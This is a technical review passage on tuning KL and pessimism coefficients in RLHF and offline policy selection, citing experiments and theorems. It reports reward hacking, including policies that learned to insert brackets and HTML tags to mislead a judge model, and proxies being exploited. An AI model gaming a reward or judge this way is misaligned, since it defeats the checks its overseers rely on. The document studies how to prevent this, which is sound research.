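No weight on the disagreement penalty can remove errors that all the reward models share. Suppose each model's error on a response is u + v, where u is common to all the models and has variance τ², and v is specific to each model and has variance s². The variance among the predictions of k models estimates s², while the error of their average has variance τ² + s²/k. If every model overrates long responses by the same amount, their disagreement doesn't change, so even a very large weight leaves this error unpenalized.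 Adding models of the same kind reduces s²/k but doesn't affect τ².

A weight tuned against a gold reward can compensate for shared errors only if those errors tend to occur where disagreement is high. There is no reason for that relationship to stay the same when the dataset or base model changes.

### Resetting the reference and lowering β

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether it matters how training reaches a policy. They trained summarization models with a version of GRPO and periodically replaced the reference policy in the KL term with the current policy, as the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had done.

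If each phase reached its optimum, these resets would be equivalent to lowering β. The first phase would end at a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β). The second would multiply this by exp(r̂/β) again, giving π_ref · exp(2r̂/β). After i phases, the policy would match the optimum for a fixed reference at β/i. For example, five phases at β = 0.1 would produce the same policy as a single run at β = 0.02, and so the same proxy and gold rewards.

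For a one-billion-parameter model, resetting the reference achieved a higher gold reward than every KL weight β tried with a fixed reference, and lowering β didn't close the gap. With resets, the win rate over reference summaries, as judged by the gold reward, rose in three of four models (from 62.2% to 78.1%, 68.5% to 76.4% and 54.1% to 70.2%) and fell from 82.5% to 82.0% in the fourth. So a sweep over β finds the best coefficient for the training procedure used, but a different procedure may do better than any point in the sweep.

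Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the sharpness of the solutions. After each reset, the gradient became large and the proxy reward rose quickly. As training continued after the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, the policy's reward became less sensitive to small changes in the policy's parameters, and the proxy's predictions about the policy's own responses became more accurate. Their proof assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, so a proxy that changes steeply between similar responses must be wrong about some of them. The proof also treats responses as points in a continuous space, which text is not, so the experiments are the main evidence for this explanation.

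The advantage of resets was less consistent elsewhere. In a test of instruction following judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately for three model sizes. Resets had a slightly higher win rate than a fixed reference for the smallest model and a lower one for the other two. For the largest model, with three billion parameters, the win rate was 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with a fixed reference. Resets also made little difference to DPO, and they require many more gradient steps.

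A more direct method penalizes the squared norm of the policy gradient and drops the KL term. In the same test it won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons, more than the tuned KL penalty's 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. The coefficient on the gradient norm replaces β and also had to be tuned.

### The best β depends on the source of the reward

In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained models of two sizes on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checks the answer and its format, and the other was a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had access to the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

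| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy when the reward came from the rule. With the judge's reward, the larger model succeeded only with the penalty, and without it accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Unpenalized policies learned to add brackets and HTML tags that misled the judge. The policy, problems and desired behavior were the same, so the best β changed because the judge's reward was easier to exploit. This supports the argument that developers can drop the KL term more safely with verifiable rewards than with learned ones.

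In a run with the judge, the gradient norm rose as accuracy began to collapse. A developer can monitor this norm without gold labels, but it isn't a reliable warning. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a proxy could also be wrong over a broad, flat region, where the gradient would stay small.

### When every tested β fails

A sweep may also yield no satisfactory value. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on math problems with verifiable rewards until its accuracy on validation problems peaked. It then continued training from that checkpoint, with the checkpoint as the reference policy, both without a penalty and with β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. The three smaller values only delayed the decline. At 1.0, accuracy was stable but no longer improved.

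The reward was accurate in this experiment, so a gap between proxy and gold reward didn't cause the decline. The model kept improving on its training problems while getting worse on new ones. The result is still relevant to RLHF because it concerns what a KL penalty can restrain. As β increased, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which training penalizes, fell sharply, but the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), fell much more slowly.

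The penalized divergence can level off while the reverse-direction divergence keeps growing. Suppose the reference policy uses ten ways of solving a problem equally often. A policy that uses one of them 99% of the time, and splits the remaining 1% equally among the others, has a penalized divergence of 2.2 and a reverse-direction divergence of 3.8. If it uses that one method 99.99% of the time, the penalized divergence rises only to 2.3, near its maximum of log 10, while the reverse-direction divergence rises to 8.0. So once a policy has largely abandoned the other methods, the penalty does little to preserve them.

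Huang, Wu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is either too weak to prevent this narrowing or so strong that it prevents learning. Their sweep is too coarse to prove this, since they tested no coefficient between 0.1 and 1.0, and one in that range might have worked. Starting from the validation peak also makes a decline more likely. The benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so the highest score among many checkpoints is probably due in part to chance.

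Their alternative adds a correct response from the reference policy to each group of sampled responses, which keeps known solutions in the training data. This stabilized training where the KL penalties had not. The result therefore supports controlling the policy's training data more than it supports a particular β.

### The gold reward is also a model

Most of these experiments used gold rewards or model judges to identify the best coefficient, and these only approximate human preferences. The gold reward that Nguyen and colleagues used agreed with the human label on 75.2% of validation pairs. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the labels, but some is probably error in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

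This omission probably makes the experiments too favorable to small coefficients. If the gold reward and the proxy both overrate confident or well-formatted answers, the gold reward can keep rising when people would see no improvement. In the earlier illustration, if such shared errors make the true b 20% larger than the measured b, the best divergence falls from 55 to 20 and the best β rises by about 65%, but the measured curve would not show this.

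The shared errors are likely to be larger when the models are related. Nguyen and colleagues built both their policies and their gold reward from Llama models fine-tuned on the same pooled data, whereas Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold reward and Qwen-based proxies. Clean labels are also favorable. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. When Aouad and colleagues instead sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model, a third of the labels changed.

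A developer with a fixed preference dataset could repeat any of these experiments by fitting a gold reward model to part of the data and a proxy to the rest. The resulting curve would show how well the proxy predicts that gold reward. But both models would be extrapolating from the same kind of comparisons, so both could assign a high reward to a response that annotators would reject.

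## Why can held-out offline data not simply choose the coefficient?

Held-out preferences record which of the dataset's responses annotators preferred, but the best pessimism coefficient depends on what annotators would think of the responses each trained policy gives. Held-out preferences therefore don't support the usual procedure from supervised learning, where developers train a model for each value of a hyperparameter and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The problem of choosing among trained policies with only logged data is called offline policy selection.

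### The penalized objective and the proxy reward

The penalized scores that policies reach in training cannot be used to choose c, because comparing them always favors having no penalty. Let F(c) be the highest value of V̂(π) − cΓ(π) over all policies. Raising c lowers the score of every policy with a positive width Γ(π) and leaves the others unchanged, so F(c) never rises as c increases. In the example with responses A and B, the winning score falls from 0.750 at c = 0 to 0.500 at c = 1.5. Comparing scores across values of β has the same problem, since a divergence is never negative.

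If the developer scores all the policies with one common coefficient c₀, the policy trained with c₀ gets the highest score by definition, so the comparison only returns the c₀ the developer chose. Scoring by the proxy reward alone is the special case c₀ = 0. The average proxy reward of the KL-regularized optimum never falls as β shrinks, so selecting by it gives the smallest β in the sweep, even where the true reward is already declining.

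Penalized scores can be compared between reward models as long as every score is a valid lower bound. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) studies one-step bandits where the best of several feature sets is unknown. Its algorithm computes a pessimistic value for each action under each set, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. This is safe because the highest of several valid lower bounds is still a lower bound. If every set can express the true reward, the loss is at most about twice the comparator's smallest width among the sets. The guarantee weakens if some sets can't express the true reward, because the bound adds up the errors of all the sets. A score computed at c = 0.2 may not be a lower bound, so this method can't safely compare it with the others.

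### Held-out preference loss

In the usual two-stage pipeline, every β uses the same reward model, so the held-out loss is the same for all the policies and can't rank them. In DPO, each policy implies its own reward, β · log(π/π_ref), but a sufficiently flexible policy can express the same reward at any β by adjusting the log-ratio. Policies trained with β = 0.01 and β = 1 would then have the same held-out loss, although the first would be much further from the reference. In practice, limited capacity and early stopping make the loss vary with β, but this variation reflects how well training fitted the dataset's responses.

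Errors on responses that are rare in the dataset barely affect the held-out loss. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the KL-regularized policy gave a wrongly rated response 69% of the time, although the reference policy gives it only one time in 10,000. If the dataset's responses come from the reference policy, only about one comparison in 5,000 includes this response, so correcting its rating would change held-out accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong et al., 2024) puts the usual accuracy of learned Bradley-Terry models at around 70%. With 6,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of that accuracy is 0.6 percentage points, about thirty times that maximum change.

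Held-out loss is more useful when coverage is good. Lee, Tucker and colleagues bound the loss of a greedy policy by

2√(C_max · E),

where E is the mean squared error of the fitted reward on the data's responses, and C_max is the largest ratio between the probability that any policy gives a response and the probability of that response in the data. With C_max = 10,000, even a mean squared error of 0.0001 gives a bound of 2, which rules out nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

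Choosing a model class by held-out loss keeps the factor √C_max and adds an error that shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of held-out examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. But in simulations, Lee, Tucker and colleagues found that this simple method eventually came close to the best class and needed less data than a more elaborate alternative. Rewards are observed directly in their examples, whereas with preferences the developer has to infer errors in reward from errors in predicted choices, which brings back the exponential dependence on the reward range.

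### Importance weighting and long responses

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy generated. Importance weighting is the most direct method. Suppose both responses in each comparison come from π_ref, and let b be 1 if the first response y wins and 0 otherwise. The average of

w · b, with w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

is an unbiased estimate of how often π would beat the reference policy. It requires neither a reward model nor the Bradley-Terry assumption, only the probabilities that the two policies assign to each response.

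The difficulty is that the importance-weighted estimate can have high variance. The average of w² over the reference policy's responses equals the coverage coefficient C(π), so n comparisons have an effective sample size of roughly n/C(π), meaning they are about as informative as that many comparisons of the new policy's own responses.

For example, suppose a prompt has 1,000 comparisons and a policy gives one particular response half the time and otherwise imitates the reference policy. If the reference policy gives that response one time in 1,000, the response's weight is 500.5, every other weight is 0.5, and C(π) is about 251, so the effective sample size is about 4. If the response appears once as y and the others win half their comparisons, the estimated win rate is 0.75 when the response won its comparison and 0.25 when it lost.

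There is a 37% chance that the response never appears as y. Every observed weight is then 0.5, so the effective sample size calculated from those weights is 1,000, its highest possible value. The usual diagnostic can therefore look best when the data contain no information about half of the policy's output.

Long responses make this much worse because w is the product of the ratios at each token. The next table assumes an average squared ratio of 1.02 at every token, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.01 per token.

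| Tokens | KL divergence | C(π) | Effective size of 60,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7.2 | 8,300 |
| 500 | 5 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 400 million | 0.00015 |

An effective size far below 1 means that the data almost certainly lack the responses that determine the policy's value.

Measured policies can be even further from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues cite RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio π/π_ref exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion, during training. This ratio averages exactly 1 under the reference policy, so the reported average must be over the trained policy's responses, which makes it an estimate of C(π). If the log-ratio averaged 25 instead, C(π) would still be at least exp(25), because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. At that value, 60,000 comparisons give an effective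 sample size of less than one millionth. An effective sample size of 600, which gives a standard error of about two points in the win rate, would require about 43 trillion comparisons.

The mismatch is larger still when the responses come from a different model. Ye and colleagues considered using Gemma-7B-it to collect data for training Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models on 15,000 prompts. If they computed that average over the smaller model's responses, C for that model is at least exp(456), a number with 199 digits. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic settings.

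Capping the weights reduces the variance but adds bias. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, suppose we cap the weights at 10 and rescale them to sum to the number of comparisons. The rare response then receives 2% of the total weight, although the policy gives it half the time, so the estimate mostly describes the reference policy. We also have to choose the cap. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since methods that avoid the exponential variance of importance weighting have their own hyperparameters.

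A policy's value may be predictable even when C(π) is very large. Two wordings of the same answer can have very different probabilities but nearly the same reward, and a reward model may generalize correctly from one to the other. Scoring the policy with a reward model replaces the variance of importance weighting with the model's bias. But the developer wanted validation in the first place to find out whether that bias is small on the new responses.

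### Picking the highest estimate favors poor coverage

The spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues describe for actions also arises when a developer chooses among trained policies. Suppose one policy has a true win rate of 0.60, which the data measure almost exactly. Ten others have a true win rate of 0.50, but the data cover them poorly, so their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each has a 16% chance of an estimate above 0.60. There is an 82% chance that at least one does, in which case the developer picks a policy no better than the reference.

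In a sweep, the bias favors small coefficients, because the policies trained with the least pessimism tend to have the worst coverage and so the largest errors in estimated value. Trying more small coefficients raises the chance that one of these policies scores well by luck, though by less than if their errors were independent, since neighboring coefficients produce similar policies.

Subtracting a penalty for each candidate's uncertainty would counteract the bias, but the developer would again have to choose the size of the penalty. Collecting new labels on the candidates' own responses avoids this problem because each estimate is then about equally reliable.

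### Selection is as hard as evaluation in the worst case

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, selecting the best policy needs no less data than evaluating a policy. This holds even though the developer only needs to know which policy is best, not how good it is.

Their proof turns any reliable selection method into an evaluation method. To evaluate a policy π, they construct a new problem with an extra first choice, which either ends the episode with a known reward r or continues into the original problem. One candidate policy takes the reward r, and the other continues and follows π. The method's choice between them shows whether the value of π is above or below r, up to the method's error. Each repetition with a new r halves the remaining interval, so seven choices locate a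 value between 0 and 1 to within 0.01. A selection method that needed much less data than evaluation would therefore make it possible to evaluate policies with equally little data.

The argument also applies to preference learning if we add a possible response with a known reward for each prompt and let one candidate always give that response. For problems with H steps and A actions per step, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as A^(H−1)/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss. In RLHF, H is usually 1 because a whole response counts as one action, but A is then the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with response length.

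The theorem is a worst-case result, so selection can be easier than estimation on particular problems. If all the candidates are equally good, for example, any choice is correct, though estimating their common value may still be hard. The candidates in the proof are arbitrary policies, whereas those in a sweep over β all come from the same data and reward model. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that exploits this relationship.

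Lee, Tucker and colleagues prove another impossibility result, which holds even for one-step bandits. They identify three sources of loss in choosing a model class: approximation error, statistical complexity and poor coverage. In supervised learning, held-out data can balance the first two. But in offline policy learning, for some nested sequences of model classes, every selection method has problems on which its loss exceeds the best class's bound by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses datasets in which some actions have far more observations than others. Any two of the sources can be balanced if the third is ignored, but a developer choosing a pessimism coefficient can't ignore poor coverage, because the coefficient is there to address it.

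### Experiments with offline selection

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) report the most encouraging experiments in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 256 policies on each of several simulated control tasks, from simple mechanical systems to a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom and camera input. The policies differed in network size, learning rate, training length and algorithm. The researchers then ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value, which they used only to check the offline rankings.

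All the offline criteria relied on a critic, a function that predicts the total future reward after an action. The critic came either from the original training or from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which keeps a policy fixed and trains a new critic for it on the logged data. Paine and colleagues compared four ways of turning a critic into a score:

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicted value at the start of an episode | Best overall, especially with FQE |
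| Average predicted value over all logged states | Slightly worse |
| Gap between predictions for successful episodes and for all episodes | Worse on nearly all tasks with FQE |
| Average error in predicting one step ahead | Poor |

The three training algorithms represent three levels of caution. Behavior cloning imitates the logged actions, critic-regularized regression (CRR) imitates them but favors those with high predicted values, and D4PG maximizes the critic's value with nothing to keep the policy close to the data. For behavior cloning and CRR, the starting value predicted by FQE had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the true value on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation was quite low.

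The original critics overestimated D4PG's policies the most, followed by CRR's and then behavior cloning's. In the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst. FQE reduced the overestimation but didn't eliminate it. The ranking therefore worked well among policies that stayed near the data but failed when the developer had to decide whether staying near the data was necessary. A developer who sweeps the pessimism coefficient down to very small values faces the same decision.

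The grid included only two values of CRR's regularization coefficient, 0.1 and 10, so the high correlations don't show that FQE can distinguish between coefficients that are closer together. Paine and colleagues also measured the loss after taking the five highest-ranked policies and keeping the one that actually performed best, which requires running all five in the environment. They used default settings for FQE, checked its sensitivity only to the number of training steps, and left tuning FQE as an open problem.

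Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a sweep over pessimism. They used conservative Q-learning (CQL), whose coefficient controls how strongly training pushes down the predicted values of actions outside the data. On two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, they trained 90 policies with different coefficients and training lengths, then ranked them with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) on five evaluation datasets per game. The FQE estimates correlated poorly with the policies' true values. They also trained policies on half of the sampled data and used the other half for selection. No selection method they tried was consistently better than picking a policy at random.

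FQE did well in two small control problems when the data covered every candidate. In a randomized version of one of them, its failures often came from greatly overestimating the value of a single policy, as expected when the policy with the highest estimate is chosen. Better coverage and a more lenient measure, which allows five policies to be tried, probably explain much of the difference between the positive and negative results. Long language-model responses resemble the poorly covered Atari data more than the small control problems, although the Atari results can't be used to infer a failure rate for RLHF.

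### What remains of these methods in a one-step problem

Many offline selection methods test candidates for consistency instead of estimating the value of their policies. In a sequential problem, a correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation, which states that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. The Bellman error measures how far a critic violates this equation on the logged data. It is hard to estimate because the squared difference between the two sides also includes random variation in the next state, so naive estimates favor critics whose targets vary little.

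Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, avoid this problem with a tournament. For each pair of critics, they put two situations in the same group if each critic assigns both situations nearly the same value. They check each critic against an update computed from the data in each group, and select the critic whose largest error across all its pairings is smallest.

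The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is close to the optimal critic and the data cover all actions and possible next states. The amount of data needed grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted loss, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data. LSTD-Tournament, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, evaluates a given policy and lowers the rate to 1/ε², under a different coverage condition. It also did better than the earlier tournament in simulations of a hopping robot.

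A good policy need not have an accurate critic. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a critic equal to 100 times the optimal one, which ranks all actions correctly but has a huge Bellman error. Pessimistic training creates a related problem by deliberately lowering some values. In Breakout, the group's Bellman-based method, IBES, tended to choose critics from early in training. The group attributes this to those critics' small values, which made their estimated errors small. More data can't correct such a choice if none of the candidates is close to optimal.

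A one-step preference problem has no next state, so these methods lose the part that distinguishes them from ordinary validation. Setting the next state's value to zero in their formulas leaves the following.

| Method | What it measures in one step |
|---|---|
| FQE | The fitted reward, averaged over the policy's responses |
| Xie and Jiang's tournament | The gap between predicted and average observed reward in each group of responses |
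| LSTD-Tournament | Whether a reward model's errors correlate with any candidate's predictions |
| IBES | The part of a reward model's error that another model can predict |

Estimating the Bellman error also stops being difficult, because the noise in the held-out rewards is the same for every candidate. But FQE is the exception among these methods. Every other method tests predictions on the responses in the data, as held-out preference loss does. These methods can help a developer choose a reward model, but the developer would first have to adapt them to comparisons, because annotators don't report rewards.

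FQE loses the advantage that Paine and colleagues found when the problem has only one step. In a sequential problem, the critic it learns depends on the policy, so retraining on the same data can remove some of the original critic's errors. In a one-step problem, the regression doesn't involve the policy, so repeating it on the same preferences returns the same reward model, which the policy has already exploited. Fitting a second reward model to held-out preferences gives it independent label noise, but it can still share the first model's errors, as can a gold reward model fitted to part of the same dataset.

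*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest positive guarantee, which concerns model complexity. It assumes a nested sequence of model classes. Its procedure, ModBE, first trains a critic using the smallest class. It then fits larger classes to the same targets, and moves to the next class only if one of them lowers the validation loss by more than a set tolerance. Using the same targets makes the losses comparable even though the next states are random.

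ModBE satisfies an oracle inequality. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its loss is no larger than the bound for the smallest class closed under Bellman updates, even though the developer does not know that class in advance. The guarantee assumes that the data cover every policy, the assumption that pessimism is meant to avoid. In the experiments, ModBE and simple held-out selection both matched the best class in a one-step bandit, but in one of the two sequential tasks only ModBE reliably rejected poor classes.

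Lee, Tucker and colleagues leave open whether comparable procedures exist for hyperparameters other than model complexity, and for algorithms that don't minimize Bellman error. Both questions apply to a pessimism coefficient in RLHF. The policies within a KL distance K of the reference form nested classes that grow with K, like the model classes in ModBE. But ModBE relies on prediction error, which held-out data can estimate for every class. For a choice of K, the corresponding loss is the shortfall in true reward, and estimating that again requires off-policy evaluation.

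## Which guarantees survive when the coefficient is tuned on data?

Theorems about pessimism assume that the developer fixed the coefficient in advance, usually at a particular value. Such a theorem can make up to four claims, and if the developer tunes the coefficient instead, some may still hold while others may not.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Validity | V̂(π) − cΓ(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy π at once |
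| Rate | The loss shrinks at a stated rate as data accumulate, such as 1/√n |
| Comparator | The loss relative to any policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy |
| Baseline | The learned policy is no worse than a given policy, such as the reference policy |

The lower-bound guarantee survives tuning if the final value of c is at least 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, Γ bounds the estimation error of every policy, and V̂ − cΓ is then a lower bound for all c ≥ 1 simultaneously. A developer can therefore choose among these values by any method, even by looking at test results, without weakening the guarantee. For c below 1, the guarantee no longer follows. In practice, developers tune c on widths with unknown constants, so they can't tell whether a tuned value of 0.3 or 5 is above the threshold.

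The rate describes a trend across dataset sizes, so tuning on one dataset can't confirm it. The rate still holds if c stays between 1 and a fixed limit as the data grow, because the bound (1 + c)Γ(π) then shrinks at the same rate as the width. If a developer retunes c for each dataset and c grows like n^(1/4), a width of order 1/√n gives a bound that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With c below 1, the loss may not shrink at all.

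The comparator claim needs validity, because when c is below 1 the bound also includes the learned policy's own width. The baseline claim follows from the same algebra when the baseline has zero width. It is also the easiest to check without a theorem, by comparing the learned policy's responses with the baseline's.

### What a grid costs

With a single reward model and a single width, the guarantees for all values of c hold on the same high-probability event. DPO and χPO fit a new implied reward for each β, so a bound that holds at one β may fail at another. By a union bound, if the bound for each of K values of β fails with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

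Making a guarantee hold for every coefficient tested loosens it only a little. For a simple average with δ = 0.05, testing ten coefficients instead of one widens Hoeffding's interval by 27%. In χPO's bound, the number of coefficients enters a logarithm that already contains the size of the policy class. If that logarithm is 1,000, testing ten coefficients increases the error ε by about 0.1%.

But the developer still doesn't know which of the K policies to use. For χPO, finding the β with the smallest bound requires knowing the comparator's coverage C. A policy chosen by some other criterion, such as a benchmark score, has only the guarantee for its own β. In the earlier table for χPO, the β-dependent part of the bound ranged from 0.20 to 1.01. Unless the developer has a reason to expect the criterion to favor smaller bounds, they can rely only on the largest value, 1.01.

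Huang and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the policy that maximizes the true reward minus the mixed penalty at weight β, so the assumption is different for each β. In the earlier example with two equally common responses and rewards of 1 and 0, that policy gives the worse response 0.03% of the time at β = 0.1, but 38% of the time at β = 1. If every policy in the class gives the worse response at least 1% of the time, the theorem can apply at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1.

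Huang and colleagues describe a setting in which one assumption, that the developer's class of reward functions contains the true one, is enough for every β. For each β, the developer builds a new policy class from the policies that are optimal for those rewards. Language model developers normally keep the same network for every β, so the policy class stays fixed and the class of implied rewards changes instead. The implied reward is β(z + log z), up to a constant for each prompt, where z is the policy's probability divided by the reference's. For a fixed set of policies, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the largest reward gap they can express ten times smaller.

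### Selecting with fresh labels

New labels on the candidates' own responses can settle the choice. For each label, the developer samples a prompt, generates one response from a candidate and one from a fixed baseline, and asks an annotator which is better, counting a tie as half a win. With N independent labels for each of K candidates, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound put every observed win rate within

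r = √(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For K = 10, N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, r is about 3.9 percentage points.

The developer picks the candidate with the highest observed win rate. Its true win rate is at most r below its observed rate, and the best candidate's true win rate is at most r above its observed rate. The chosen policy's true win rate is therefore within 2r, or about 7.7 points, of that of the best policy on the grid.

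| Candidates | Labels for each | Total labels | r (points) | 2r (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 7.7 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 14.4 | 28.8 |

A finer grid barely changes r if each candidate still gets 2,000 labels, but it makes the comparison much less precise if the total stays at 20,000 labels. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. For win rates near 50%, a normal approximation puts the chosen policy within about 4 points of the best instead of 7.7.

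The same labels can support the baseline claim. Suppose the developer deploys the chosen policy only if its observed win rate exceeds 50% + r (53.9% here), and otherwise keeps the baseline. Then, with 95% probability, the deployed policy wins against the baseline at least as often as it loses. This holds however the developer trained the candidates, even if every assumption behind their pessimism was false.

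The labels for each candidate must be independent. If you collect ten labels on each of 200 prompts, and two labels on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 labels are about as informative as 540 labels on separate prompts, and r roughly doubles. The candidates can all use the same prompts, because the union bound doesn't require independence between candidates.

### What the selection certifies

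The result concerns the win rate among these annotators on this distribution of prompts. It doesn't extend to average reward, even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose the baseline's responses all have a reward of 0. A policy whose responses all have a reward of 0.5 wins 62% of its comparisons. Another policy's responses have a reward of 5 half the time and −3 the other half. Its average reward is 1, twice that of the first policy, but it wins only 52% of its comparisons, so a developer who selects by win rate picks the first policy.

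Selecting a policy by win rate also doesn't restore the original theorem's bound. The chosen policy is close to the best of the ten candidates, but all ten may be overoptimized, and a well-covered comparator outside the grid may be much better.

If annotators could rate responses directly on a reward scale from 0 to 1, selection would recover more of the theorem's guarantee. Suppose we train seven policies with χPO, starting at β = 0.02 and halving β each time, with ε = 0.02 and all constants set to 1, as in the earlier table. For any comparator with C up to 2,500, one of these values is within a factor of √2 of the best β, which raises the β-dependent part of the bound by at most 6%. The selected policy is nearly as good as the best candidate, so its guarantee covers all these comparators at once. With 2,000 ratings for each candidate, the bound for C = 25 is about 0.38, including the selection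 error, compared with 0.62 for β = ε without selection.

This argument requires χPO's assumptions to hold at all seven values, as well as new data. Lee and colleagues note in their work on ModBE that their earlier impossibility theorem rules out comparable selection bounds when the logged data cover only a good policy. Labeling the candidates' own responses avoids this problem because those labels cover each candidate by construction.

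### Reused prompts and biased judges

The winner's observed win rate tends to be too high. If ten candidates all have a true win rate of 50%, the highest observed rate averages 51.7% with 2,000 labels each and 55.4% with 200. The bound of 2r already allows for this bias, but a developer who reports the observed rate as an estimate of the winner's quality will tend to overstate it. Estimating the winner's rate from a second batch of 2,000 labels removes the bias and gives a margin of 3.0 points.

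Repeated tuning is a more serious problem, because the bound assumes that the developer chose the candidates before seeing any results. Suppose a developer scores ten policies with an automatic judge on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts, trains ten more based on the winner, and continues for five rounds in total. Even if the developer follows a fixed plan and sees only which policy won each round, they could end up testing any of 111,110 policies. A union bound over all of them raises r from 3.9 to 6.2 points. If the developer also sees the scores, the number of policies they could end up testing is far larger, and the bound can become useless.

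Using new prompts in every round avoids this growth. The developer then only needs to divide δ among five rounds, which gives r = 4.4 points. Human annotators have to label the new responses in any case, but the policies can still become specialized to the prompts if these are reused.

A judge model that shares the proxy's errors biases the selection. Suppose people prefer a cautious candidate to the baseline 57% of the time and an aggressive one 52% of the time, but the judge overrates the cautious candidate's win rate by 1 point and the aggressive one's by 10. The measured win rates are then 58% and 62%, and the developer picks the worse policy. More judgments would make both estimates more precise without changing their order. The choice would still be correct if the judge overrated both candidates equally. But policies trained with a small coefficient exploit the proxy's errors most,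 so a judge with the same errors tends to favor small coefficients.

Human labels on a sample of the judge's comparisons can correct the bias, but this reduces the number of human labels needed only slightly if the judge and the annotators often disagree. At a disagreement rate of one quarter, about the rate for the gold reward in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the difference between the judge's label and the human label is as noisy as the human label. Subtracting the average difference then takes as many human labels as estimating the human win rate directly. The best weighted correction would take about a quarter fewer.

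### Comparing with a baseline under the same adversary

Relative pessimism is a training method designed to guarantee that the trained policy is no worse than the baseline, for a whole range of coefficients, before anyone tests it on fresh labels. It scores a policy by its worst-case improvement over the baseline, evaluating both under the same reward function.

The difference from ordinary pessimism shows up with two policies and two reward functions that both fit the data.

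| | Value of baseline | Value of alternative | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under r₁ | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Under r₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Worst case | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Ordinary pessimism picks the alternative because its worst-case value is 0.4 and the baseline's is 0.3. If r₁ is the true reward, this choice loses 0.4 relative to the baseline. Relative pessimism keeps the baseline because the alternative's worst-case improvement over it is negative.

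Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduce relative pessimism and call the resulting property robust policy improvement. The proof is simplest with a confidence set. Let D_r(π) be the improvement of π over the baseline π₀ under the reward function r, and let π̂ maximize the smallest D_r(π) over all r in the set. If the set contains the true reward r*, then

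V(π̂) − V(π₀) = D_r*(π̂) ≥ min D_r(π̂) ≥ min D_r(π₀) = 0.

The first inequality holds because r* is in the set, and the second because π̂ maximizes the worst-case improvement. The last step holds because the baseline's improvement over itself is zero under every reward function. Enlarging the set doesn't affect any of these steps, so the guarantee holds for every radius above the smallest valid one.

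The earlier guarantee relative to the reference policy, for linear rewards and c ≥ 1, is a special case.

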